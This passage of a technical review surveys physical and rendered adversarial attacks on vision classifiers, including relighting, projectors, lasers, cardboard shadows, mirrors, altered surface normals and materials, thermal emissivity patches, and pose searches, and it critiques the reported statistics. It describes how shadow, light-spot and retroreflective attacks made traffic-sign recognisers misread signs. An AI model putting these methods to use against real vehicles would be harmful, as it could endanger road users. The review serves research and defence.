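Liu and colleagues' simplifications are no longer necessary. A path tracer follows many random paths of light through a scene and averages them, which produces cast shadows, reflections and light that bounces between surfaces. In *Differentiable Monte Carlo Ray Tracing through Edge Sampling* (2018), Li, Aittala and colleagues built a path tracer that also computes derivatives for lights, materials, vertices and the camera. Mitsuba 3, a successor to the renderer that Xiao and colleagues used to test their meshes, computes similar derivatives.

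Researchers have mostly used differentiable renderers to recover the lighting in existing images. *Inverse Global Illumination using a Neural Radiometric Prior* (2023) stores the unknown light as a panorama and adjusts it through Mitsuba 3 until the rendered images match the given ones. *Locally Orderless Images for Optimization in Differentiable Rendering* (2025) recovers the position of a distant light from its reflection in a shiny sphere. An attacker could use the same procedure but optimize a classifier's loss instead of the difference between the rendered and given images.

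*Scene Parameter Saliency via Differentiable Light Transport* (2026) comes closest to this. It traces image scores, including scores from neural networks, back through several bounces of light to the scene's parameters. The computation is the same as in an attack, but the paper uses it to explain which parts of the scene influence the score.

Some recent attacks also treat lighting as a condition under which the attack must keep working. *R-PGA* (2026) optimises adversarial camouflage for an object represented as small soft blobs, each with its own albedo, roughness and normal, and lit by a panorama. This separates the paint from the light, so the attacker can search for paint that works under many kinds of light.

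The closest work to a lighting attack with realistic shadows is *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (Madan, Pfister and colleagues, 2021), which uses an evolution strategy instead of gradients. The researchers trained classifiers on about half a million images rendered with random lamps and cameras. For images that a network labelled correctly, they then searched for a nearby lighting condition that made it fail. The search could change a lamp's position, aim, size and colour, but only within the range used in training. It found an error in 42 per cent of cases, with an average change of 6.52 per cent in the lighting.

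Unfamiliar lighting cannot explain these errors, because the networks were trained on the same range of lighting. However, depending on their type, the networks correctly labelled only 58 to 82 per cent of newly rendered images of the training objects. Since at least one random setting in six fails, finding a failure near a correct image is unsurprising, and the small average change is the more informative result.

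As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a success rate for an attack that optimises light alone with gradients from a path tracer. Hull and colleagues call lighting attacks underexplored and attribute this to a lack of tools for realistically controlling light across a whole scene. Given Mitsuba 3's capabilities, a lack of tools can be only part of the reason.

If the lamps are fixed in place, the attacker doesn't need a differentiable path tracer. Light from several lamps adds up, however often it bounces, so one can render the scene once with each lamp alone and compute any mixture as a weighted sum. The gradient for each lamp's strength follows from that lamp's rendering, as it does for the spherical harmonics. Moving a lamp is harder because the edges of cast shadows move across pixels and make them jump from bright to dark. Li, Aittala and colleagues account for these jumps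 by sampling points along the edges.

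## Adversarial lighting in photographs and real scenes

An attacker can manipulate the lighting of a scene without a 3D model of it. If they have only a photograph, they can relight it with a generative image model. An attacker with access to the real object can use a projector, a mirror or a piece of cardboard to change the light that falls on it.

### Relighting a photograph

The Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), which Liu, Ruan and colleagues introduced in *When Lighting Deceives* (2025), relights photographs to mislead CLIP models. Liu, Tao and colleagues used 147 numbers to describe distant light on a mesh. ITA uses 12, which describe three soft spots of light on the flat picture. Spot i has a centre (x_i, y_i), an intensity I_i and a radius r_i, and at point z it contributes

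F_i(z) = I_i · exp(−‖z − (x_i, y_i)‖² / (2r_i²))

This is a Gaussian curve, which falls to 61 per cent of its peak at one radius from the centre and to 14 per cent at two radii. The intensity can range from 0.5 to 1 and the radius from 10 to 50. The sum of the three spots is a map of where the light should fall.

The map and the photograph then go into IC-Light, a relighting program built on a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. The spots have no depth, so they don't correspond to lamps at definite places in the room, and IC-Light has to estimate how their light would fall on the objects.

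A softmax function turns CLIP's scores for how well the new picture matches each label into probabilities. The attack tries to lower the probability p of the correct label, subject to two penalties. One is LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the old and new pictures. The other applies to spots less than 50 apart and stops all three from merging into one. Written as a quantity to minimise, the total is

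log p + 0.1 · (LPIPS penalty) + 0.01 · (spacing penalty)

The signs in the paper's formulas are inconsistent. The attack is supposed to maximise the adversarial loss, −log p, but the penalties are added to it, and the algorithm sorts the totals from low to high. Since the attack did reduce accuracy, the code presumably used consistent signs.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues treat IC-Light as non-differentiable because of its diffusion process, so they search with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy. In each round, it draws 20 settings of the 12 numbers, relights the photograph under each and ranks the settings by their loss. It then moves the centre of the draws towards the best settings and stretches the distribution along the directions in which they lay, so it learns which numbers to change together. For example, if the loss falls only when two spots move left at the same time, later draws will tend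 to move both. The search runs for up to 200 rounds, so one photograph can require 4,000 relit pictures. ITA succeeded most often with two spots, although the main experiments used three.

### How much the search adds to random light

Liu, Ruan and colleagues chose 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, covering 30 categories of clearly visible objects. Each CLIP model had to pick the right label from COCO's 80 category names. These are the shares it got right:

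| Model | Original photographs | Random light | Optimised light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% |

The paper reports a 54 per cent success rate against OpenCLIP, calculated as 100 per cent minus the accuracy after the attack. This figure includes photographs that the model had already misclassified before the attack. Among the photographs it initially classified correctly, the rate is about 53 per cent, assuming that relighting corrected none of its earlier mistakes. For OpenAI's CLIP, the same adjustment lowers the rate from 49 to 45 per cent.

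Random light accounts for about half of the accuracy drop on OpenCLIP and more than half on OpenAI's model. The CMA-ES search lowered accuracy by a further 9 to 25 percentage points. This comparison may overstate the benefit of CMA-ES, because the search can try thousands of settings for each photograph, while the baseline uses random settings without selection. Using the worst of 4,000 random settings as the baseline would be a fairer test.

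It's also unclear how much of the drop in accuracy under random lighting comes from the lighting itself. IC-Light regenerates the whole picture, so it may also change textures, backgrounds or small details. The LPIPS penalty discourages such changes in the optimised pictures but can't rule them out, and GPT-4o rated even the randomly lit pictures less natural than the originals. The paper doesn't report a control that runs the photographs through IC-Light while keeping their lighting roughly the same, which would show how much accuracy falls from regenerating the pictures alone.

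EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four models, lost the least accuracy, and Liu, Ruan and colleagues suggest that size makes a model slightly more resilient. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP have the same ViT-L/14 design but lost 34 and 42 points under optimised light.

The relit pictures also misled models that answer questions about images. Liu, Ruan and colleagues computed the attack against a CLIP image encoder, then gave the pictures to models that use that encoder and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64 per cent of questions correctly for the original photographs, 50 per cent under random light and 43 per cent under optimised light. OpenFlamingo's accuracy fell from 45 per cent to 40 per cent under random light and 19 per cent under optimised light.

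These scores are whole percentages printed to two decimal places, which suggests that each was measured on only 100 questions. If so, the search's extra 7-point drop over random light on LLaVA-1.6 could be chance. But the search lowered the scores of all six models by 7 to 21 points more than random light did, so the overall effect is probably real. LLaVA-1.6 dates from early 2024, and these figures may not hold for the vision-language models of 2026.

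### Projectors and lasers

ITA's pictures come from a program, and no one has to place a lamp anywhere. On a real object, the attacker's light mixes with the light already there. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, describe this mixing in detail for a projector. Their attack, OPAD, models the colour that the camera records at each pixel as

g = V · M(f) + b

where f is the colour value sent to the projector, M is the projector's uneven response to that value, and b is the background light. V is a 3 by 3 matrix that describes how strongly each projected colour registers in the camera's red, green and blue channels. It differs from pixel to pixel because it depends on the surface. Six calibration photographs are enough to estimate the model.

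A projector can only add light, so OPAD starts by shining an even grey on the object so that it can darken some places as well as brighten others. An ordinary pixel attack then proposes a change to the camera's picture. OPAD works backwards through the model to find the matching projector pattern, clips values that the projector can't emit, and computes what the camera would see. It repeats this for 20 steps, and then the attacker projects the pattern once.

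Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested 64 targeted attacks on four real objects, using two networks, four target labels and two kinds of limit on the change, and 31 of them (48 per cent) succeeded. The surface made a large difference. All 16 attacks on a cardigan worked, compared with 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear. The camera registers little of the projected pattern on a shiny or strongly coloured surface. A bright red shirt, for example, already gives nearly the highest value in the red channel, so adding red light barely changes that value.

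Calibration also affects how often the attack succeeds. In 15 attacks on a book, OPAD succeeded 10 times, while an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole picture succeeded 3 times. On a metal stop sign, the projected pattern still worked after the camera moved by 30 degrees. It failed when the camera zoomed out a long way or used a very high sensitivity setting, which saturated many pixels.

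Strong daylight makes b large while the projected part stays the same. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a 3,600-lumen projector, which delivers at most 3,600 lux if its beam covers one square metre, while direct sunlight delivers roughly 100,000 lux. In full sun, the projector can brighten the surface by less than 4 per cent, or about 7 levels for a pixel at level 200. In an office lit at 400 lux, the projector's light would be nine times as strong as the room's. Gnanasambandam and colleagues caused a classifier to label a real stop sign outdoors as a speed limit of 30, but this probably depended on modest daylight.

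A laser is simpler to aim but offers less control. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) sent a beam across the camera's view of an object and adjusted the beam's physical parameters by random search with restarts. Gnanasambandam and colleagues object that this attack is untargeted and puts practically no limit on the size of the change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) report in *RFLA* that the attack works in the dark but poorly in strong light.

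Hu (2022), in *Adversarial Laser Spot*, used a genetic algorithm to tune small laser spots and reported that they also fool networks in the daytime. This is plausible because a laser concentrates its power. Five milliwatts on a spot 5 millimetres wide gives about 250 watts per square metre, a quarter of full sunlight and all in one colour. But on a distant sign, a spot that small would cover few of the camera's pixels.

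### Shadows

A shadow attack removes light from the object, so strong sunlight helps it. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked traffic-sign classifiers with a triangular shadow, which is defined by only six numbers, the coordinates of its three corners. Their simulation multiplies the image's lightness inside the triangle by a factor k and leaves the colours unchanged. They set k to 0.43, the average in a collection of photographed shadows. Because lightness is not proportional to the amount of light, this factor corresponds to about 13 per cent of the original light for a white surface.

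They found the corners by particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidate triangles moves around the picture, each drifting towards its own best position so far and the group's best. The search needs only the classifier's confidence scores. The attack fooled a network trained on the American sign collection LISA in 98.2 per cent of test images and one trained on the German collection GTSRB in 90.5 per cent. A successful attack took about 100 queries on average.

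Clouds and haze scatter sunlight into the shadow and make it paler. At k = 0.7, or about 41 per cent of the original light, the success rates fell to 72.7 and 66.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues also list scenes with several light sources as a difficulty, because each source partly lights the shadow cast by another.

For the physical test, they searched for a triangular shadow that worked on average over randomly blurred, tilted and brightened copies of the image. They then used a piece of cardboard in sunlight to cast the shadow on a 25 mph speed-limit sign, and filmed the sign while approaching it. The network misread the sign in all 220 frames, and read it as 35 mph in 96 per cent of them. Because the error is so consistent, a car couldn't correct it by voting over several frames. In a dark stairwell, shadows cast with a flashlight and cardboard caused errors in 95 to 100 per cent of frames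 for four signs.

The outdoor result covers only one sign, however, and Zhong and colleagues cut the sign out of every frame by hand. A car would have to find the sign first, and the shadow's effect on that step is unknown.

*Adversarial Catoptric Light* (2022) criticises the attack because the cardboard has to be very close to the sign. It has to be close because the sun is about half a degree wide in the sky, which blurs the edge of a shadow by about 9 millimetres for every metre between the cardboard and the sign. At 10 metres, the blur would be 9 centimetres, which is a lot on a sign 60 centimetres across.

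The sun also moves a quarter of a degree across the sky each minute, which shifts the shadow of cardboard one metre away by at least 4 millimetres. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this movement to make a sign misleading only at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour. In their simulation of eight German speed-limit signs, the error lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes.

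### Mirrors and flashlights

A mirror also works better in bright sun, because it reflects more light when the sunlight is stronger. A good flat mirror can nearly double the light on a sunlit patch. Wang and colleagues placed a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cut-out in front of a mirror to control the colour and shape of the reflection. They again used particle swarm optimisation, this time to search over the position and size of a circle, the corners of a polygon on the circle, and the polygon's colour and opacity.

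On 1,000 digital images, rectangles fooled six ImageNet classifiers in 98.9 to 99.8 per cent of cases. These rates overstate what reflected light can do, because the program blends the picture with the chosen colour at up to 70 per cent opacity, so the polygon acts like tinted film. Red over a white area, for example, lowers the green value from 255 to as little as 76. A red beam adds red light without reducing the green. The camera could darken the green only by lowering its exposure, which would affect the whole picture.

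Wang and colleagues tested the attack with real light on only six printed images. They restricted the colours to eight that they could produce, computed rectangles against ResNet-50 and photographed the lit prints from 2 metres away. Sunlight fooled the network in 39 of 48 photographs (81 per cent) and a flashlight in 42 of 48 (88 per cent). The rates were the same for VGG16 and DenseNet121, so the attack seems to transfer well, but with six images, one unusually easy or difficult picture can shift the result by many points. Wang and colleagues expect fog and rain to weaken the attack.

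Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, trained a neural network on pairs of images with and without a spot of light to predict how light changes a particular sign. The network can reproduce effects that a fixed formula misses, such as red areas losing saturation or black lettering reflecting the beam. The attack then adjusts only the centre and radius of a circle. It estimates the slope of the loss by finite differences and restarts from a random point when the slope is close to zero.

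They split the images into day and night scenes by brightness and attacked two networks for each sign collection. These are the success rates after 120 queries:

| Network | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, network 1 | 65.1% | 94.2% |
| GTSRB, network 2 | 60.9% | 93.4% |
| LISA, network 1 | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| LISA, network 2 | 73.0% | 98.8% |

Hsiao and colleagues report a clear day–night gap only on GTSRB and attribute it to a shortage of night images in its training data. But their second LISA network has a gap of 26 points, so the training data can't be the only cause. A spot of light also stands out more against a dark sign, and the networks may be less certain about dark pictures even before the light is added.

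Hsiao and colleagues ran their physical test on four working traffic signs on a campus. A round mirror fooled the classifier on all four by day, and a flashlight did so at night. Success on four out of four signs is consistent with a true success rate as low as 40 per cent. The attack also required first filming 20 seconds of light moving over each sign to adjust their prediction network.

Training on altered images makes both shadow and light-spot attacks less successful. When Zhong and colleagues added random shadows to the training images, their attack's success rate fell from 98 to 59 per cent on LISA and from 90 to 74 per cent on GTSRB. Hsiao and colleagues trained on light spots computed by their attack, which reduced its daytime success rate from 61–82 per cent to 12–21 per cent. The shadow and spot attacks differ, but the larger improvement from training on adversarial examples is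 consistent with Liu, Tao and colleagues' experiment with light projected onto oranges.

### CLIP models and commercial cars

The high success rates for shadows and light spots come from attacks on small networks that distinguish a few dozen signs. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tested both attacks against the CLIP models, using their COCO photographs. Shadows lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy from 97 to 84 per cent and EVA-CLIP's from 98 to 95. Light spots lowered no model's accuracy by more than 3 points.

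The pictures may explain part of this contrast, since a shadow that fits on a cropped traffic sign can cover much of what identifies the sign. Liu, Ruan and colleagues also ran the two attacks with their original settings, for comparison with their own attack, and other settings might have worked better against CLIP. Even so, a success rate above 90 per cent on traffic signs doesn't carry over to image recognition in general.

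*Trapped by Their Own Light* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that attacks involving light can affect production cars. The attacker sticks a patch of retroreflective material, which sends light back towards its source, onto a traffic sign, and the victim's own headlights illuminate the patch. The attack succeeded at least 60 per cent of the time against the sign recognition of two 2024 models, a Toyota Yaris and a Nissan E-Note. However, the attacker has to touch the sign and controls the material rather than the lamp.

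*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) combines a fluorescent patch with an ultraviolet lamp that can switch it on. The attack had a success rate of 98.3 per cent in low light. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) leaves the sign untouched and reflects an infrared laser off it, because people would notice a visible projection or a shadow that doesn't match its surroundings.

*Trapped by Their Own Light* also tests a defence based on retroreflection. Polarising filters on the light source and the camera stopped at least 75 per cent of the patch attacks on stop signs and speed-limit signs.

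## Surface normals and reflectance parameters as targets

If a renderer takes surface normals and material as separate inputs, an attacker can change an object's shading without moving any vertices or lights.

### A separate normal for each pixel

The differentiable renderer that Zeng and colleagues used takes as input an image rather than a mesh, with two angles at each pixel that give the direction of the surface normal. The attack computes how the classifier's output depends on each angle, changes every angle slightly, and repeats this for at most 120 steps.

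On a matte surface, turning one of these normals changes the brightness of a single pixel. The attacker can therefore set each pixel's brightness almost separately, as in a pixel attack, but has less control over its colour. Zeng and colleagues say this local effect is why normals were the easiest of their physical parameters to attack, with success on nearly nine images in ten. Turning normals also leaves the object's outline fixed, which avoids a problem with moving vertices, where the gradient misses jumps in colour at the outline.

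### Normals that belong to no surface

A real surface can't have an arbitrary normal at every point. Seen from a distant camera, it has a height z at each position (x, y) in the picture, and the normal n determines its two slopes:

p = ∂z/∂x = −n_x / n_z

q = ∂z/∂y = −n_y / n_z

The rises and falls around any closed loop on the surface add up to zero, because the loop ends at the height where it started. For a smooth surface, this implies ∂p/∂y = ∂q/∂x, which is called the integrability condition.

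Tilting a single pixel's normal can make a normal map geometrically inconsistent. For example, a block two pixels wide and two high is flat except for the top-left pixel, which is tilted by 5.7 degrees and so rises to the right with a slope of 0.1. A clockwise path through the pixel centres starts at the top left. Its first step crosses half a pixel with slope 0.1 and half a flat pixel, so it climbs 0.05 pixel widths. The other three steps are level, because the tilted pixel slopes only from left to right. The path therefore returns to its starting point 0.05 pixel widths higher, which is impossible on a real surface.

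Giving the bottom-left pixel the same tilt would close this loop, because the third step would then descend by 0.05, but it would break the loop just below. On a real surface, one tilt therefore always requires others. Moving a mesh vertex produces the other tilts automatically. If the vertex rises, the faces on all sides slope up towards it, and any loop across them climbs as much as it descends. Liu and colleagues compute the normals from the vertices, so their attack always satisfies the condition.

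Zeng and colleagues do not require the altered normals to correspond to a real surface. Their view of 448 by 448 pixels has about 400,000 angles, while a height map of the same view would have only about 200,000 values, so roughly half of the attacker's degrees of freedom correspond to no real shape. Their update rule makes violations likely because it uses only the sign of each gradient. If two neighbouring pixels have gradients of opposite sign, the rule pushes their angles in opposite directions.

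Zeng and colleagues' result doesn't show that a real object with slight bumps would fool the network. To test this, one could fit the closest real surface to the altered normals, render it and run the classifier again, but they don't report doing so. If the tilts in the normals were random, the fitted surface would preserve only about half of their total squared size. The vertex attacks of Xiao and colleagues are better evidence that such an object would fool a network.

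An attacker could avoid the problem by optimising a height map instead of the angles of the normals. Height changes around any closed loop would then sum to zero, so the normals would always fit a possible surface. *Neural Differential Appearance Equations* (2024), which models how materials change over time, already computes its normals from a height map.

### What the reflectance parameters control

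In computer graphics, a material usually has a diffuse colour (its albedo), a specular strength and a roughness. The specular strength sets how much light the surface reflects in a mirror-like way, and the roughness sets how widely that light spreads. Many programs add a metalness parameter, because metals have almost no diffuse reflection and tint their highlights.

Zeng and colleagues used a less intuitive description, the directional-statistics BRDF, which adds up several peaks of the form

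exp(κ cos^γ θ) − 1

Here θ is the angle between the normal and the direction halfway between the light and the camera, and κ and γ control the height and width of the peak. κ and γ also vary with the angle of the incoming light, so one material needs many parameters. *Material Editing Using a Physically Based Rendering Network* (2017), which introduced the renderer, used three such distributions and 108 parameters per material. Zeng and colleagues mention no constraint limiting the altered parameters to those of real materials.

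The effect of roughness is easier to see in the Phong model, where a smaller exponent k means a rougher surface. Multiplying the highlight by k + 1 keeps the total reflected light about the same when k changes. Suppose a ball 200 pixels across has a lamp directly behind the camera, and its highlight adds 200 brightness levels at the centre. If k falls from 100 to 25, the highlight changes as follows:

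| Distance from the centre of the highlight | Levels added at k = 100 | Levels added at k = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 200 | 51 |
| 6 pixels | 97 | 43 |
| 12 pixels | 11 | 25 |
| 20 pixels | 0 | 6 |

The highlight becomes twice as wide and about a quarter as bright at its centre. Changing this one number alters about 2,300 pixels by at least one level. The attacker can't choose the pattern of the change, because the centre must get darker while the ring around it gets brighter.

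This pattern helps the attacker only if it happens to match the changes the classifier is sensitive to. Suppose all 2,300 pixels changed equally, and each change helped or hurt the attack at random. Most of the effects would cancel, typically leaving a total of about 48 times the effect of one pixel (the square root of 2,300). An attacker who controlled each pixel separately could make every change help, for a total of 2,300 times. Zeng and colleagues' material attack succeeded on fewer than one image in five, which they similarly attribute to the global effect of each parameter.

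The attack may also have stopped too early. With ResNet-34 as the victim, the limit of 18 levels per pixel clipped an average of 6.3 pixels in attacks on normals and none in attacks on material. The small steps and the maximum of 120 iterations may therefore have restricted the material attack more than the per-pixel limit did.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked a model that answers questions about rendered scenes. Some questions asked whether an object was metal or rubber, but changing the material fooled the model about as often on these questions as on the others. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to their limit on visible change, which ruled out large changes of material.

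### Whole-object settings and surface patterns

Zeng and colleagues' material attack uses one set of parameters for the whole object, and their attack in Blender also gives each object a single colour. Against the question-answering model, the Blender attack often succeeded mainly by changing the colour of the object that the question was about, although the algorithm had no access to the question.

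If reflectance can vary from point to point, the attacker has a reflectance map, which amounts to a texture. Hull and colleagues therefore count reflectance as part of texture in their survey, and the texture attacks they describe mostly change colours and patterns.

Several recent attacks include reflectance in the renderer but still optimise paint. *R-PGA*, for example, models metalness and roughness. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a BRDF to simulate direct and reflected light on camouflage. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* (2025) optimises a colour map wrapped around a vehicle.

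Liu and colleagues suggested in 2018 that extending their derivatives to materials could enable "adversarial materials". Little work on this has followed for ordinary cameras, and a brief search as of October 2026 found no published attack that optimises gloss, roughness or metalness, although one may exist.

The necessary derivatives exist. *Differentiable Neural Radiosity* (2022) adjusted the materials of three teapots in a room lit mostly by indirect light, including the roughness of a metal one, until they reached chosen target values. An attacker could optimize a classifier's loss instead. They could also varnish a sign with matte and glossy patches, but the pattern would show mainly where a highlight fell on it, and the highlight would move with the camera.

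Retroreflective patches avoid this difficulty. A car's headlights and camera are close together, so light that the patches return towards the headlights also reaches the camera from many positions of the car. *Trapped by Their Own Light* reports success rates of at least 93.4 per cent in dynamic tests at 35 metres, but a much lower rate against a commercial system. The patches are made of a fixed material and cover only part of the sign, so they are also a surface pattern.

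The same is true of the ink in *The Fluorescent Veil*, whose colour, intensity and size the attacker can choose. The ink absorbs ultraviolet light and emits visible light, so an ordinary BRDF can't describe it.

### Emissivity and thermal cameras

Researchers have done more with materials in the thermal infrared. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that a surface gives off, which per square metre is

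j = ε σ T⁴

where T is the absolute temperature, σ is a constant, and ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1. An opaque surface reflects the fraction 1 − ε of the radiation that reaches it, so changing the emissivity also changes the reflectance.

An attacker can alter either the temperature T or the emissivity ε. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) changed the temperature with warming and cooling pastes, and Zhu, Huang and colleagues used an insulated coat to keep body heat in. Neither method depends on emissivity.

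Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, used aluminium film with an emissivity of about 0.1 on cars with an emissivity of about 0.8. The material was fixed, so they optimised only the shapes and positions of five stickers. They deformed separate 3D meshes and used the meshes' shadows as outlines, hoping to find better shapes than they would by optimising flat patterns directly. They also smoothed the meshes, because spikes would have made the stickers hard to produce. On two real cars, the stickers hid the car from the detector Faster R-CNN in 91.49 per cent of cases, compared with 6.21 per cent for randomly shaped stickers and 0.66 per cent for none. The gap between optimised and random stickers shows that the pattern matters, not just the presence of cold-looking film.

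Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdvDyn*, made a patch whose emissivity can change after a person puts it on. It has 24 cells in a 6 by 4 grid, and a voltage of up to 2.5 volts in either direction changes each cell's emissivity by up to 0.32. The wearer can therefore switch between a pattern for vegetation and one for city streets. Chen and colleagues also tested fixed patches of aluminium foil and insulating tape:

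| Patch | Success among vegetation | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Foil, general pattern | 82.4% | 52.8% |
| Foil, vegetation pattern | 91.2% | 31.0% |
| Foil, city pattern | 68.6% | 80.4% |
| Switchable device, vegetation pattern | 82.4% | 41.7% |
| Switchable device, city pattern | 68.6% | 56.3% |

Matching the pattern to the background helped with both kinds of patch. But even when set to the right pattern, the device did only about as well as a single foil patch with the general pattern. Its coarser grid and limited range of emissivity may explain this. The figure for dynamic patches in the abstract is up to 91.55 per cent, well above the device's best result in the table.

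The device's percentages are consistent with samples of 51 images among vegetation and 48 in the city. If those were the actual sizes, switching to the right pattern fooled the detector in only seven more images in each place, which is weak evidence for the benefit of switching. In digital tests, the attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on YOLOv5 but only 24 per cent on YOLOv8.

*MEC-Patch* (Huang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to "adversarial materials". It divides a patch into cells like a dartboard and chooses a material for each cell from a library of, for example, 20 metals, polymers and coatings. Each material has a visible colour and an emissivity, so one patch can attack an ordinary camera and a thermal camera at the same time. Because the choices are discrete, it uses an evolutionary search, which favours patches that fool the detector, blend in with the background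 and cover little of the vehicle.

The attack succeeded in 64.1 to 86.1 per cent of cases across five detectors and three image collections. In a separate test on YOLOv5, replacing the material model with directly fitted infrared brightness lowered the infrared success rate from 76.8 to 17.4 per cent. All these tests were digital. Success rates were lower, at 53.5 to 59.0 per cent, in simulated scenes with snow, desert or night-time streets.

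The simulation also simplifies the physics in a way that favours the attack. Huang and colleagues compute infrared brightness from emitted radiation alone, arguing that it dominates when the object is warmer than its surroundings. They conclude that changes of temperature rescale the pattern but preserve its relative contrast. If one includes reflected radiation from surroundings at temperature T_s, two materials at the same temperature T differ by

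(ε₁ − ε₂) × (σT⁴ − σT_s⁴)

The difference in radiation between two materials disappears when the object and its surroundings are equally warm. For a car at 30 °C in surroundings at 10 °C, materials with emissivities of 0.8 and 0.1 differ by about 80 watts per square metre, while a calculation that ignores reflection gives 335. A patch that works in the simulation could therefore have much less contrast on a real car, especially one that has been parked for hours and cooled to the temperature of its surroundings.

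## Searching for object poses and camera viewpoints that cause errors

An attacker can also leave an object's shape, surface and lighting unchanged, and simply turn the object or photograph it from somewhere else.

### Six numbers

Three angles and three distances describe the pose of a rigid object. Yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll leans it to one side. The distances shift it sideways, vertically, and towards or away from the camera. To apply a pose, the renderer moves every vertex v of the mesh by the same rule:

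v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + T

Each R is a rotation and T is the shift. All the vertices move together, so the shape stays the same.

A camera's viewpoint also takes six numbers to describe. Turning an object by 30 degrees shows the same side of it as moving the camera 30 degrees around it in the opposite direction. But if the lamp stays fixed, turning a matte object changes its shading, while moving the camera does not.

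With so few parameters, an attacker doesn't need gradients from the renderer. Finite differences can estimate the gradient with only 12 renderings, and random search is also practical. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (*Strike (with) a Pose*, 2018) drew a million random poses for each object under each of three lighting levels. Their non-differentiable renderer was several orders of magnitude faster than the differentiable one they also tried.

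Random search also works well when the loss is uneven. A classifier's prediction can change several times as an object turns, so the loss has many local minima. Gradient descent usually finds one near its starting point, whereas random samples can land near any of them.

### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 that looked most realistic and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. Twenty were vehicles, and most of the others were street objects, such as a traffic light and a park bench. Inception-v3 correctly labelled 83 per cent of the renderings in ordinary upright views.

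They then drew each angle from the full circle and each position from a large volume in front of the camera, keeping the object's centre in the frame. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled 3.09 per cent of these poses correctly. The figure ranged from 0.29 per cent for a jeep to 49.88 per cent for an umbrella, and averaged about 7 per cent over the 30 objects. Accuracy was low at all three lighting levels.

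In a second test, Alcorn and colleagues started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly and redrew one number at a time, 100 times each. These are the median results:

| Number redrawn | Share of draws that caused an error | Smallest rotation that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 83% | 8.0° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.2° |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.3° |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | – |
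| Vertical position | 49% | – |
| Sideways position | 42% | – |

The 8-degree figure was measured from random poses that the network happened to get right. Many of these may already have been close to an error, so the figure doesn't mean that a network fails when someone tilts an ordinary view of a bus by 8 degrees. However, the test could also have missed smaller rotations that cause errors, because 100 draws over a full circle are 3.6 degrees apart on average.

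The network was typically less confident when it was wrong, with a median confidence of 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones. A system that ignored low-confidence answers would therefore avoid many of the errors, but not all, because wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7 occurred throughout the range of poses.

### What the 3 per cent figure measures

Alcorn and colleagues report that networks misclassify 97 per cent of an object's pose space. That percentage depends heavily on which poses the sample includes.

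Distance is one reason. The ordinary views, which were classified with 83 per cent accuracy, were 4 to 8 units away. In their differentiable renderer, the object's centre was between 2 and 30 units from the camera. The ordinary renderer had a depth range of the same length, so it probably covered the same distances. If so, nearly four fifths of the random poses were further away than any of the ordinary views. An object that just fills the frame at 4 units would, at 30 units, span only about 40 of the 299 pixels across Inception-v3's input. At the closest distances, the frame may cut off much of the object.

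Orientation matters even more, because when pitch and roll are uniformly random, the top of the object points within 30 degrees of straight up in only about 4 per cent of draws. About 1 per cent of draws also meet the limit of 8 units. A network that recognised every upright object at an ordinary distance, and nothing else, would therefore score about 1 per cent. The median of 3.09 per cent is low mainly because ordinary views are rare in the sample.

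Requiring the exact label lowers the score further. The eight objects with the lowest accuracy were all road vehicles, including a jeep, a minivan, a minibus and a pickup. ImageNet has a separate class for each of these, so calling the jeep a pickup counts as an error.

A supplementary test with balls helps separate the effects of rotation and distance. Inception-v3 misclassified three footballs in only 4 to 5 per cent of random poses. A football looks much the same from every side, which suggests that distance alone causes few errors if the object has a distinctive pattern. The error rates for a volleyball and a table-tennis ball were 47 and 48 per cent, but many of the wrong labels were reasonable, such as "golf ball".

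Alcorn and colleagues put every object in front of a plain background to test recognition of the object itself. This removed context, such as a road or pavement, that might have helped the network in a photograph. They also concede that assigning an arbitrary pose to a class is "an ill-posed task", since some views don't contain enough information. Many of the failures are still genuine errors. Inception-v3 failed on clear, close views of an overturned bus, which a self-driving car may have to recognise.

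### Whether people recognise the same views

Alcorn and colleagues describe many of the misclassified images as recognisable to people, but they report no test with human participants. The closest comparison is *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), which used 3D models of 51 other kinds of object, again on a plain background, and changed only the rotation.

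They rendered 180 random rotations of each object and gave them to EfficientNet, a strong classifier trained with 300 million additional images. They selected 51 images that EfficientNet labelled correctly and 45 that it mislabelled. For each image, people and models chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

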